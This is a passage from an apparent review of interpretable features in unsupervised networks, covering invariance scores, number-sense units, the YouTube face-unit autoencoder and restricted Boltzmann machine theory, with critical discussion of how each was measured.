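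With ordinary K-means, only one first-layer unit would be on at a time, and the second layer would have little to combine. Hu and colleagues instead assigned each patch to several of the nearest centroids. In the 2014 version, each input activated 3 of the 200 first-layer units and 10 of the 200 second-layer units. The first layer learned edges, and many second-layer units looked like corners or junctions in weighted-sum pictures. Tested with the angle stimuli, the second-layer units gave distributions similar to those of the sparse DBN and the V2 cells. Training took about two minutes, compared with 87 minutes for the sparse DBN.

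One step in their measurement makes the match less exact than it looks. K-means has no activation probability, so they defined a second-layer unit's response as:

r = C − ‖w − v‖²

Here w is the unit's centroid, v is the first layer's output, and C is the largest squared distance in the test. Adding a constant does not change which angle gives the peak, but it changes which responses count as close to the peak. For squared distances of 2 and 5, the second response is 63% of the first if C is 10 and 83% if C is 20. The match in preferred angle is therefore stronger evidence than the match in tolerance.

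Hu and colleagues also retrained the sparse DBN and varied the target activation of its second layer. With a target of 0.02, the second-layer units looked like the edge detectors below them. Corners and junctions appeared at 0.03 and 0.04, below the 0.05 that Lee and colleagues had used. So in this network, a second layer learns corners only if the target lets its units be active often enough, not simply because it is stacked on a layer of edge detectors.

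### A score for invariance

Angle profiles measure how much change to a drawing a unit tolerates. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), by Goodfellow, Le and colleagues including Lee and Ng, proposed a score that applies to any unit and any gradual change, including the changes in a video.

The difficulty is that a unit that is always on tolerates everything and detects nothing. To rule this out, Goodfellow and colleagues define a unit as firing when its value exceeds a threshold, and give each unit its own threshold. Some of their units took values between −1 and 1 and could signal a feature with a low value, in which case the sign is reversed first. Two rates then describe a unit:

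- The global firing rate, G, is the share of randomly chosen inputs for which the unit fires. They set each threshold so that G is 0.01, or as close above it as possible.
- The local firing rate, L, comes from inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as any. Each input is changed by small amounts, and L is the share of all the resulting images for which the unit fires.

The invariance score is:

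S = L / G

In the video test, the changed versions of an image patch are the patches at the same place in the five frames before it and the five after. Suppose a unit has 20 strong inputs, which gives 220 frames including the originals, and fires for 66 of them. Then L is 0.30, and if G is 0.01, the score L/G is 30. The highest possible score at that G is 100, for a unit that fires in all 220 frames. A unit that is always on has L = G = 1 and scores 1.

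Goodfellow and colleagues filmed natural scenes at 60 frames per second. They used separate videos for sideways movement, rotation in the plane of the image, and rotation in depth, which changes the angle from which the camera sees an object. They also ran the test with gratings, shifting or turning the stripes. The video and grating results agreed closely for sideways movement across 378 one-layer autoencoders. They agreed less well for rotation in the plane, perhaps because a person turned the camera by hand and added other movements.

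### Small gains from depth, larger gains with pooling

The networks learned from still photographs of outdoor scenes without artificial objects, taken in different areas from the videos. The choice of penalties made a large difference for one-layer autoencoders. Their average score was 25.88 without a sparsity penalty or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The best combination of the two scored 32.41 and produced Gabor-like edge detectors.

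To measure the effect of depth, Goodfellow and colleagues trained 73 autoencoders with one to three layers and various amounts of weight decay. They took the best network of each depth and retrained it 100 times from new random weights. The average score rose significantly with depth (p < 10⁻⁶⁰), but the rise was small compared with the gain that the right penalties could produce in a single layer. Deeper networks gained tolerance to both kinds of rotation and lost a little tolerance to movement.

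Such a small p-value mainly reflects the number of repetitions. Retraining rules out lucky starting weights, but some of the small advantage could come from tuning, because a deeper network has more settings and the group chose those settings for their invariance scores. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that merely stacking autoencoders may not be enough to learn invariant features.

A two-layer convolutional DBN gained much more:

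| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted gratings | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Turned gratings | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Movement in video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth in video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The largest relative gain, about 80%, was for rotation in depth, the most complex change in the set. The video scores are still low in absolute terms. With G at 0.01, a score of 19.3 means a unit fires in about 19% of the frames around its best inputs.

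Part of the gain comes from pooling, which makes units tolerate small shifts whatever the filters have learned. The second layer pools again, and its pooling units cover 31×31 pixels instead of 11×11, so a shift of a few pixels is smaller relative to the area they cover. This also helps with invariance to rotation in depth, because over a twelfth of a second rotation mostly moves each part of the image a short distance. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance is hard-wired and treat the result partly as a check that their score works. They did not include a convolutional DBN with random filters, which would have shown how much training added.

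### No units for object categories after training on natural scenes

Goodfellow and colleagues also wanted to measure invariance to object identity. They computed the mutual information between each hidden unit's response and the Caltech-101 categories, a measure of how much knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the category. None of their networks gave good results, and the researchers suspected that existing algorithms could not learn units highly selective for these categories from natural images alone.

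The failed test supports the view that the convolutional DBNs of Lee and colleagues learned category-selective features largely because of their training images. But the networks also differed in scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training images. Goodfellow's autoencoders received patches of 14×14 pixels and his convolutional DBN had only two layers, while Lee and colleagues found their most selective features in a third layer with much larger windows. A unit that receives only a small patch is unlikely to distinguish a chair from an elephant, whatever images it was trained on.

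### Units that respond to the number of objects

Edges and angles are local properties of an image. Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a 'visual number sense' in hierarchical generative models*, tested for a property of the whole scene, the number of objects in it. They trained a DBN with two hidden layers on 51,200 unlabelled black-and-white images. In Stoianov's public copy of the data, *emergent-visual-number-sense*, each image has 30×30 pixels and contains 1 to 32 non-overlapping rectangles that together cover 32 to 256 pixels.

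More objects usually cover more pixels, so a unit that measures total area would seem to respond to number. The images varied the two independently, which allowed Stoianov and Zorzi to separate them with a regression for each unit in the second hidden layer:

activity ≈ β₀ + β₁ log(number) + β₂ log(area)

A unit counted as a numerosity detector if β₁, its coefficient for numerosity, was far from zero and β₂, its coefficient for area, was close to zero. Other units showed the opposite pattern and tracked area, and many showed neither pattern.

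A numerosity detector's activity rises or falls steadily as objects are added, rather than signaling one particular number. Some neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys respond in the same way. The logarithm of the number of objects explained 82% of the variation in the detectors' average activity. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual units, so a single detector may follow number less closely than the average does.

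Stoianov and Zorzi also worked out how the network computes number. Most first-layer units were centre-surround detectors, which respond to a spot that differs from its surroundings, rather than the oriented-edge detectors that networks learn from photographs. A numerosity detector adds up the outputs of many centre-surround units in one part of the image, and a few first-layer units that track total area inhibit it. For example, if the centre-surround units contribute 3 for each object and 0.1 for each pixel the objects cover, eight objects give 30.4 when they cover 64 pixels and 43.2 when they cover 192. Inhibition of 0.1 per pixel reduces both totals to 24, and sixteen objects of any size give 48.

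This account makes the detectors more credible because it explains how a unit could ignore area without being trained to. It also implies that each unit responds only to the number of objects in its own region, so representing the number in the whole image takes many units together.

To measure how precise this information is, Stoianov and Zorzi trained a linear classifier on the second layer to decide whether an image had more than 8 objects, or more than 16. It classified 93% of new images correctly, and its errors depended on the ratio between the two numbers, as people's errors do. The usual measure of precision is the Weber fraction, w. Two numbers that differ by a proportion of 2w can be told apart about 95% of the time. The network's w was 0.15, close to that of human adults, so it could reliably tell 16 objects from 21. On four further sets of images, which controlled object size,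 total area, shape and density, w stayed between 0.13 and 0.17.

### Other properties that change with number

The regression controls only for area. When objects are scattered at random, a larger number tends to spread over more of the image. A unit that measured the outline of the whole group could therefore have a large β₁ and a β₂ near zero, and be mistaken for a numerosity detector. The set of images with two densities partly addresses this, but it tests the classifier, not the individual units.

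Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, examined such properties more systematically, using images of dots in which the number, size and spacing of the dots varied independently. Forty people and 144 DBNs judged which of two images had more dots. There were 12 DBN architectures, each started from 12 different sets of weights, and a classifier on top of each network chose between the images.

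Testolin and colleagues estimated how much each property influenced the choices and combined the estimates into a vector. The angle between this vector and the number axis shows how much properties other than number mattered, with zero meaning that only number did. The angle averaged about 11 degrees for people and 4 degrees for fully trained networks. Networks that had seen the training images only once averaged about 16 degrees, and their choices followed the total perimeter of the dots more closely than the number of dots.

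Testolin and colleagues also tested whether images that differ in some property produce different patterns of activity in the hidden layer. In their best architecture, after one pass through the training images, the patterns correlated most strongly with the outline of the group (0.69, compared with 0.51 for number). After 200 passes, the correlations were 0.33 for number, 0.33 for total perimeter and 0.30 for the outline, so number had become as prominent as any other property, but the layer also reflected the other two.

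They describe number in these networks as a population code, meaning it is spread over many hidden units. They also write that the effect of other visual properties on single units "awaits systematic examination". A good match between the classifier and human judgements therefore does not show whether any one unit responds to number alone.

### Number units in untrained networks

An untrained network can also contain units that pass a test for number. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, repeated the 2012 analysis on a similar network before and after learning. They fixed the first layer to centre-surround filters and gave the second layer random starting weights. They also looked for number-selective units, whose response peaks at one number.

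| Measure | Random second layer | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numerosity detectors, by regression | 23 | 62 |
| Number-selective units | 108 | 135 |
| Weber fraction | about 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy when size cues agree with number | 99% | 97% |
| Accuracy when size cues conflict with number | 65% | 96% |

The accuracies are for pairs in which one image has twice as many objects as the other. In the pairs with conflicting cues, the image with more objects has the smaller total area, contour length and object size. Learning raised accuracy on these pairs by 31 percentage points but increased the count of number-selective units by only a quarter, so that count is a poor guide to what the network has learned.

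Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, went further and argued that such units can be an artefact of the statistics. They noted that Stoianov and Zorzi drew their test images from the same distribution as the training images. This is true of the main test, but the four control sets departed from that distribution. Their main target was a 2019 study by Nasr and colleagues, which reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer of an object-recognition network were selective for number.

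Nasr and colleagues used an analysis of variance to identify number-selective units. A unit qualified if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but not between three styles of dot image, either overall or in how it depended on number. They used seven images for each combination of number and style. When Zhang and Wu used 20 images per combination, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and at 80 it reached zero. With the original seven images, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network qualified.

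The result is good evidence against units that respond to number and are completely unaffected by style, but it doesn't rule out units that respond mostly to number, so Zhang and Wu went too far in concluding that the object-recognition network has no number sense. The threshold of 0.01 should let through only about 1% of units that do not depend on number at all, so chance does not readily explain 9.6%. The decline more likely comes from the second half of the criterion. A unit might depend strongly on number and very slightly on the style of the image. With seven images, noise hides the slight dependence and the unit qualifies, but with 80 the dependence becomes significant and the unit no longer qualifies.

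Zorzi and Testolin's count of number-selective units comes from the same kind of test, so it would probably also shrink with more images. Their regression is less affected because it relies on the size of the coefficients, which does not systematically fall as the sample grows.

A network's units can also pass the strict test even if the network hasn't learned number in general. Zhang and Wu trained a network with labels to recognise 16 numbers, and about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. The network was 95.6% accurate on images like those it had learned from, but accuracy fell to 64.2% when object sizes varied by 50% more than in training.

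Other studies have also found number-selective units in untrained networks. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found them in AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognising objects, after randomly shuffling the weights in each layer. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 7.7% of units in one layer of an untrained AlexNet were selective for number, compared with 5.7% after training on photographs. The untrained and trained networks were about equally accurate at judging which of two images had more dots (84.5% and 85.4%).

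The two versions differed on a harder task. Cho and colleagues showed them pairs of images with black and white dots and trained a linear classifier to pick the one with the higher proportion of white dots. In the difficult pairs, that image had fewer white dots than the other. The untrained network scored 49.9%, no better than guessing, and the trained one scored 60.6%. In all 12 types of network they examined, training made the activity patterns for number and proportion more distinct from each other. AlexNet had fewer number-selective units after training, but they were more sharply tuned, so someone who only counted them would have concluded that the network had become less sensitive to number.

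## Face and cat units in a large autoencoder

The number detectors were learned from synthetic images, and the face parts in convolutional DBNs were learned from folders of clean photographs. Le and colleagues asked whether a unit for one class of object can form when nobody has labelled or sorted the images. They had in mind the "grandmother neuron", a brain cell that responds to a single kind of thing, or even a single person. If unlabelled images are enough to produce such a unit, a baby could in principle learn to group faces just by seeing many of them.

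The training images were 200×200-pixel colour frames from 10 million YouTube videos, one frame per video. A standard face detector, run on 100,000 random patches of 60×60 pixels, found a face in fewer than 3% of them. The faces varied in position, size and orientation. Nobody picked the frames to teach a network about faces or pets, but human choices still shaped the collection, since people tend to film both.

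### Three stages of filtering, pooling and normalisation

The network is a sparse autoencoder with nine layers, made up of three stages that each have the same three layers:

1. In the filtering layer, each unit computes a weighted sum over an 18×18 window of its input.
2. In the pooling layer, each unit takes the square root of the summed squares of the filtering units in a 5×5 neighbourhood.
3. In the contrast normalisation layer, each unit subtracts a weighted average of the values around it and divides by their overall strength.

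After the third step, a unit's value expresses how strongly it responds compared with its neighbours, and it can be negative.

Training changes only the filtering weights. For each stage the objective is to minimise:

Σᵢ ‖W₂W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾)²)

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stage's input for image i, and W₁ and W₂ are the encoding and decoding weights. Hⱼ contains the fixed weights that pooling unit j uses to sum squared filter responses, ε is a small constant, and λ is 0.1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity of the pooling units.

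The second term also affects which filters share a pool. Suppose two filters respond to an image with values of 3 and 4. They add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty if they belong to different pools, but only √(9 + 16) = 5 if they share one. Training therefore tends to put filters that are active for the same images into one pool. The pooling unit then stays active when the image changes from one filter's preferred pattern to the other's, so some of its tolerance comes from learning.

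A DBN learns one layer at a time, but Le and colleagues trained all three stages together on the sum of the stages' objectives. Their network doesn't define probabilities over images, so it can't generate a face by sampling. Unlike a convolutional DBN, it doesn't share filters across positions, which is why it needs about a billion weights. Le and colleagues argue that unshared weights let a network learn tolerance to changes other than shifts. Because the weights aren't shared, a face unit is a single hidden unit that covers one region of the frame, whereas a "feature" in the convolutional DBN was a group of units. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

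### The best unit's score on 37,000 images

The test set had 13,026 face photographs from the public dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild and 23,974 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Le and colleagues resized each image to fit the area that a top-layer unit covers. They found each unit's lowest and highest values on the test set, tried 20 equally spaced thresholds in between, and kept the one that best separated faces from other images. They used the same procedure for human bodies and cat faces, with test sets that had the same proportion of positive images as the face test set.

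| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| K-means | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Deep autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Deep autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
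| Best unit, no contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit, full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The face unit eliminates about 48% of the errors that come from always answering "no". The cat unit eliminates about 28%.

The linear filter is a stricter baseline than its name suggests, because Le and colleagues chose it from 100,000 random patches of the training images. They measured each patch's similarity to every test image and kept the patch that separated faces best. That patch probably showed a face, so 74.0% is roughly the accuracy one can achieve by comparing images with a single stored picture. For faces, neither K-means nor the two deep autoencoders did better than the linear filter, although each also used 1,000 machines for three days. Depth and unlabelled data were therefore not enough by themselves to beat it. Contrast normalisation accounts for 3.2 points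 of the face unit's 7.7-point lead over the filter. Le and colleagues did not report a version without pooling.

Le and colleagues also displayed the 48 test images that activated the face unit most strongly, and used activation maximisation to construct an input that would activate it as strongly as possible. The constructed input looked like a face. The 48 images add little evidence, because the researchers had already chosen the unit for its high responses to faces in the same test set. The constructed image is more independent evidence, since it depends only on the network's weights.

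Finally, they added a classifier to a network trained in this way on YouTube and ImageNet images, and fine-tuned the whole network with ImageNet labels. It reached 15.8% accuracy on about 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. The same network without unsupervised training reached 13.6%, so learning from unlabelled images accounts for about a third of the improvement. Like the classifier results for convolutional DBNs, these accuracies don't measure what any single unit detects.

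### Choosing the best of many units

Le and colleagues selected the face unit and its threshold on the same images used to score it. This usually inflates a score, but here the effect is small. With 37,000 images, one unit's measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so the highest score among a million equally good units would exceed their true accuracy by only about one point. The network with random weights reached only 67.0% with the same selection.

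A single unit reveals little about the rest of its layer. Le and colleagues do not report how many other units were selective for faces, or what a typical unit responded to. Their result shows that a face unit can exist in such a network, but not that the network represents each object with a single unit.

The choice of test images may also have raised the unit's score. All the faces came from one dataset and all the other images from another, so any consistent difference between the datasets, such as how photographers framed the subject, could have helped separate faces from other images. The test for bodies avoids this problem because its positive and negative images came from the same benchmark. The best unit in that test still beat the best linear filter by 8.6 points.

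Another flaw has the opposite effect. Many ImageNet pictures contain people, so some of the face unit's apparent false alarms may have been correct detections. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, screened 1.28 million ImageNet images for faces, including those of primates and cartoon characters. They removed the images with faces and the categories that then had too few images left, which eliminated nearly half of the collection.

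Even so, a unit with 81.7% accuracy makes many errors, and the high share of faces in the test set makes it look better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose the unit correctly classifies 81.7% of faces and 81.7% of other images. In the test set, where 35% of the images are faces, 71% of the images above its threshold would be faces. If only 3% of images were faces, the figure would be 12%.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured this gap in AlexNet, a network trained on labelled photographs. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one hidden unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, which made it a butterfly detector by the standard of an earlier study. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the test images did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than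 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. A set of top images, like the 48 that Le and colleagues displayed, can therefore look perfect even when the unit is a poor detector.

### Training without faces

In the most informative control, Le and colleagues removed every training frame in which the face detector found a face, then trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%. The architecture and selection procedure were the same, so most of the unit's advantage must have come from training on images with faces. Some of the drop could be due to losing other things that appear with faces, such as hair and shoulders.

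The remaining accuracy of 72.5% is still 5.5 points above that of the network with random weights. The detector probably missed some faces, but features learned from other objects could also partly separate faces from the test set's other images. Xu and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which two people as well as a detector checked the images for faces. They trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 images, with labels for 736 categories. Two channels (groups of units that share a filter) in its last convolutional layer still responded more to faces than to any of 204 other categories, compared with four in a normally trained AlexNet.

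Face channels in the network trained without faces were much less selective. Their average response to faces was 1.29 times their response to the next strongest category, compared with 3.63 times in the normal network. They also responded about as strongly to upside-down faces as to upright ones, while the normal network's face channels responded clearly more strongly to upright faces. A unit can pass a statistical test for faces without training on faces, but such training makes it more selective and more sensitive to how a face is arranged.

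### Shifts, scaling and rotation

A unit that detects faces in general should keep responding when a face moves or turns. Le and colleagues shifted ten face images by up to 20 pixels and scaled them by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. To test rotation in depth, they used photographs of ten other people turning from a frontal view to a profile. They plotted the face unit's average response and concluded that the unit was robust to all these changes.

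Tolerance to rotation is the most interesting of these results because, unlike tolerance to small shifts, it has little to do with the network's design. But the test used only ten faces, and the average response can stay high even if the response to some faces drops sharply. Le and colleagues also did not apply the same changes to other objects or test a network with random weights, so the curves do not show how much of the tolerance is specific to faces.

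### Face units from other training methods

The result does not depend on training the stages jointly. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) built a similar network with 1.8 billion weights and trained it one stage at a time, on three machines with graphics processors. Its best units reached 88.2% for faces, 80.2% for upper bodies and 73.0% for cats, where guessing would give 64.7%. Training all the stages together afterwards lowered the objective but did not improve these scores. A network with 11 billion weights did worse on all three, with 86.5%, 74.5% and 69.4%, so adding weights alone did not make the best units more selective. Ng also co-wrote this study and Le advised on it, so it is not a fully independent replication.

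An autoencoder isn't necessary either. Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, used K-means on 57 million random 32×32-pixel patches from YouTube thumbnails. They estimated that far fewer than 0.1% of the patches contained a well-framed face. Their method had four steps:

1. Learn 6,400 filters from 8×8 patches.
2. Group similar filters and take the highest response in each of 128 groups.
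3. Combine these responses from the 16 parts of each 32×32 patch.
4. Run K-means again on the result to learn 150,000 features.

They scored each feature by the area under its precision-recall curve for faces. The best feature reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a linear classifier trained on the pixels of labeled images. The best feature from K-means run directly on the pixels of whole patches scored 0.64, even though its training images contained more faces. Pooling similar filters before learning larger patterns therefore seems to matter more than the choice between K-means and an autoencoder. The lack of pooling may also explain why the K-means baseline of Le and colleagues, which clustered whole shrunken images, did no better than a linear filter.

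People had usually framed their subject in the video frames, but almost none of the random patches contained a properly framed face, so framing can't be the source of the selectivity. However, only a handful of the 150,000 features were good face detectors, and faces were the most common object in the thumbnails.

### What else a face unit responds to

Telling faces from random objects is a fairly easy test, because few random objects look like faces. A unit that detects a round, symmetrical shape with dark spots in the upper half could do well on it. Le and colleagues did not report how the face unit responded to masks, clocks or dog faces, or whether the cat unit responded more strongly to cats than to other furry animals.

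Later studies of other networks that learned without labels used harder tests. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and these units remained selective on a second, independent set of images. They then set all the face units to zero and measured how much accuracy fell in each of 1,000 object categories. Switching off the scene units produced a different pattern of losses (correlation −0.21), so the two groups contributed to recognising different things. Le and colleagues did not test whether their face unit affected anything the network did.

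A second image set also helps resolve a disagreement about untrained networks. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that about 250 of the 43,264 units in one layer of a random network responded significantly more to faces than to other images. Prince and colleagues found such units in an untrained AlexNet, but the units' preference for faces did not carry over to the second set. These results are consistent with the 2012 study, where the random network scored low, because a significant difference in average response can be far too small to classify images well.

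Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, used one set of images to choose face units in eight networks and two other sets to test them. About 3.6% of the units in the final stage qualified, and in the tests they responded more on average to faces than to objects, bodies, scenes or symbols. Units chosen in the same way from earlier layers did not keep their preference for faces. The final-stage face units also responded to properties that faces share with other things. In every network, they responded more on average to curved textures, such as bubbles, than to straight-edged ones, such as metal gratings, and more to round chairs than to angular ones.

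## Theory and single-unit experiments on restricted Boltzmann machines

Searching a trained network can find a face unit, but it does not show why the unit formed or whether a similar network would have one. Theory partly explains this for RBMs, because their energy function determines exactly how hidden units and pixels depend on each other. Researchers have also switched single hidden units on, held them at chosen values or removed them to test what a unit contributes to the network's output as well as what it responds to.

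### The guarantee for stacked layers

Hinton and colleagues based their proof that an extra layer can improve a DBN on a lower bound for the log-probability of an image v:

log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h | v) [log p(h) + log p(v | h)] − Σₕ Q(h | v) log Q(h | v)

Here h is a pattern of activity in the first hidden layer, and v is the image. Q(h | v) is the probability of h in the upward pass, p(v | h) is the probability that the downward pass turns h into v, and p(h) is the probability that the model produces h. The two sides are equal only if the upward pass gives the exact probability of each hidden pattern, as it does in a single RBM.

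When a second RBM is added on top, Q(h | v) and p(v | h) stay fixed. Only p(h) changes, and it appears in just one term of the bound, Σₕ Q(h | v) log p(h), which is the average log-probability that the new RBM assigns to the hidden patterns the image produces. Training the new RBM on those patterns therefore raises the bound.

Suppose the first layer has one hidden unit. The downward pass produces a certain image with probability 0.08 when the unit is on and 0.02 when it is off. In the RBM's own samples, the unit is on half the time, so the image has probability 0.05. Given this image, the upward pass turns the unit on with probability 0.8. A second layer trained only on this image would have the unit on 80% of the time. The lower bound on the image's probability would rise from 0.05 to about 0.061, and the actual probability would rise to 0.068.

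The bound and the actual probability differ because the upward pass is no longer exact once p(h) has changed. Further training can raise the bound while the actual probability falls, though never below its value before the new layer was added.

The guarantee has two conditions. The new RBM must start as an upside-down copy of the one below, so Hinton and colleagues assume that all layers have the same number of units. Each RBM must also learn by the exact rule, and they note that the guarantee does not hold under contrastive divergence. Their own digit network met neither condition, since its layers differed in size and learned by contrastive divergence.

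The bound depends only on the probabilities of whole patterns of hidden units, so it doesn't require any single unit to have a meaning. Suppose one hidden unit is on for a vertical stroke and another for a horizontal stroke. One could recode the patterns so that the second unit is on when exactly one of the two strokes is present. Each pattern would still have its own code, and if each new code kept the probabilities of the pattern it replaced, the bound would stay the same even though the second unit no longer detected the horizontal stroke.

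An RBM could not learn this code, because a logistic function of a weighted sum cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. So if an RBM's units turn out to be readable, it must be because of the RBM's form, its training and the data.

### Three ways a hidden layer can represent an image

Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used methods from the physics of magnets to work out when an RBM builds images from parts. They distinguished three regimes, two of them named after magnetic materials.

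| Regime | Hidden units for one image | What one unit's weights can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Ferromagnetic | One strongly active | A whole pattern |
| Spin glass | All weakly active, with no coherent pattern | Nothing recognisable |
| Compositional | Several out of many strongly active | A part that many images share |

Only the compositional regime fits the idea of a hidden unit as a detector for a stroke or an object part. To see whether training produces this regime, Tubiana and Monasson trained an RBM with 400 hidden units on black-and-white MNIST digits. The hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose output stays at 0 until the input passes a threshold and then rises linearly with it.

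For a typical digit that the network generated, about 240 units were silent and the rest ranged from weakly to strongly active. To count the strongly active ones without choosing a cutoff, Tubiana and Monasson used a participation ratio:

L = (Σⱼ hⱼ³)² / Σⱼ hⱼ⁶

If K units are equally active and the others are silent, L equals K. Weakly active units add almost nothing, so activities of 2, 2 and 0.5 give an L of about 2.03. L averaged about 20 for generated digits, far more than 1 and far fewer than 400. People write most digits with one or two movements of the pen, so the "elementary strokes" that Tubiana and Monasson saw in the weights, which they print for four units, must be short fragments. A related generative model with only 24 hidden units also learned strokes or loops, according to *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025).

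The weights became sparse during training, as most shrank towards zero and a few grew large, even though no penalty forced this. The effective share of non-zero weights fell from 1 to about 0.1, leaving a typical unit connected to roughly 78 of the 784 pixels. Fitting the data can therefore be enough to produce local features on digits, whereas Lee and colleagues needed a sparsity penalty to get edges reliably on natural images.

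### Conditions for the compositional regime

To find out what this regime requires, Tubiana and Monasson analysed RBMs with random weights. Each weight was 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise +1/√N or −1/√N with equal probability, where N is the number of pixels. They calculated which regime had the lowest energy and found four conditions for the compositional one:

- The weights are sparse, so p is small.
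- The weights that remain are strong enough for the hidden units to nearly determine each pixel.
- The hidden units respond nonlinearly, with a high enough threshold.
- The biases of the pixels keep a suitable share of them on.

The threshold matters because most units do not match a given image. Each of them still receives a small random input, which a linear unit passes on to the pixels. If 380 such units each added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a pixel's input, the total noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.9. Units with a threshold stay at 0 and add nothing. An RBM with linear units can also represent only dependencies between pairs of pixels, and rotating its hidden layer does not change the probability of any image.

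The theory also predicts that the number of strongly active units is inversely proportional to p, so an image needs about twice as many units if each covers half as many pixels. Tubiana and Monasson tested this by training RBMs on MNIST with penalties that gave different levels of weight sparsity, and the counts agreed well with the prediction. To predict how closely active units matched the image, they had to account for pixels near the border connecting to few hidden units.

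A DBN normally has binary hidden units instead of ReLUs. Tubiana and Monasson report that simulations with binary units showed no qualitative difference. *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, a 2025 review by di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, describes later calculations that found a similar regime for binary units and for more realistic weights.

These conditions concern how many units are active, not whether people can recognise what the units detect. In the random RBMs, a unit's non-zero weights fall on pixels scattered across the image, so its "part" has no shape. The strokes that an RBM learns get their shape from the digits in its training data. The compositional regime allows one unit to represent one part, but people may have no name for that part.

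### Detecting a combination of pixels

A detector for a part should respond more to a combination of pixels than to the pixels separately. To measure this, one can sum an RBM's probabilities over all states of the hidden units, which leaves a model in which groups of pixels interact directly. The interaction of two pixels is how much turning both on adds to the log-probability beyond what each adds alone. The interaction of three pixels is how much turning all three on adds beyond the contributions of the single pixels and the pairs.

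The table gives these amounts for a binary hidden unit with a weight of 3 to each of three pixels.

| Bias of the hidden unit | Interaction of each pair | Interaction of all three |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.55 |

With a bias of −6, the value at which Norouzi's group fixed the biases in its digit layers, the unit strongly favours all three pixels being on together. With a bias of 0, having all three on adds less than expected from the pairs, because the unit is already almost fully on when one pixel is. A bias that keeps a unit off for most inputs can therefore make it detect a combination of pixels without any change to its weights.

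In *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, di Sarra and Roudi (2026) calculated the interactions between pixels in RBMs with random, normally distributed weights. Strong interactions among many pixels were rare and hard to learn with binary units and ReLUs. The exception was a unit whose activity grows exponentially with its input. Its average interaction is multiplied by ⟨eʷ⟩ − 1 with each additional pixel, where ⟨eʷ⟩ is the average of e raised to the weights, so larger groups of pixels interact more strongly if ⟨eʷ⟩ is above 2. DBNs do not normally use exponential units, so their training has to find the less common weights and biases that make a binary unit detect a combination of pixels.

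### Broad patterns before fine ones

An RBM starts with small random weights and does not learn all its features at once. Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, followed the order of learning by writing the weight matrix as a sum of modes:

W = Σₐ wₐ uₐūₐᵀ

Each mode combines a pattern uₐ over the pixels with a pattern ūₐ over the hidden units, and has strength wₐ. Early in training, the modes line up with the principal components of the data. Their strengths grow exponentially, and faster in directions with more variance.

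Suppose the data form four clusters, in two pairs of similar clusters. During training, the RBM's weights first grow along the direction that separates the pairs, and at some point the images it generates abruptly split into two groups. The weights later grow along a second direction, which splits each group in two. Bachtis and colleagues showed that these splits are phase transitions, like the one in which iron becomes magnetic as it cools.

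Bachtis and colleagues' theory predicts that the first split happens when the strength of the strongest mode reaches 4. In RBMs trained on real data, the best-fitting critical strength was 4 for photographs of faces, 4.45 for MNIST and 5.25 for human genomes. They had expected values slightly above 4 because real RBMs have biases, which the calculation leaves out. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*, had already reached the same conclusion about early training, that the first modes to grow reflect the strongest correlations in the data.

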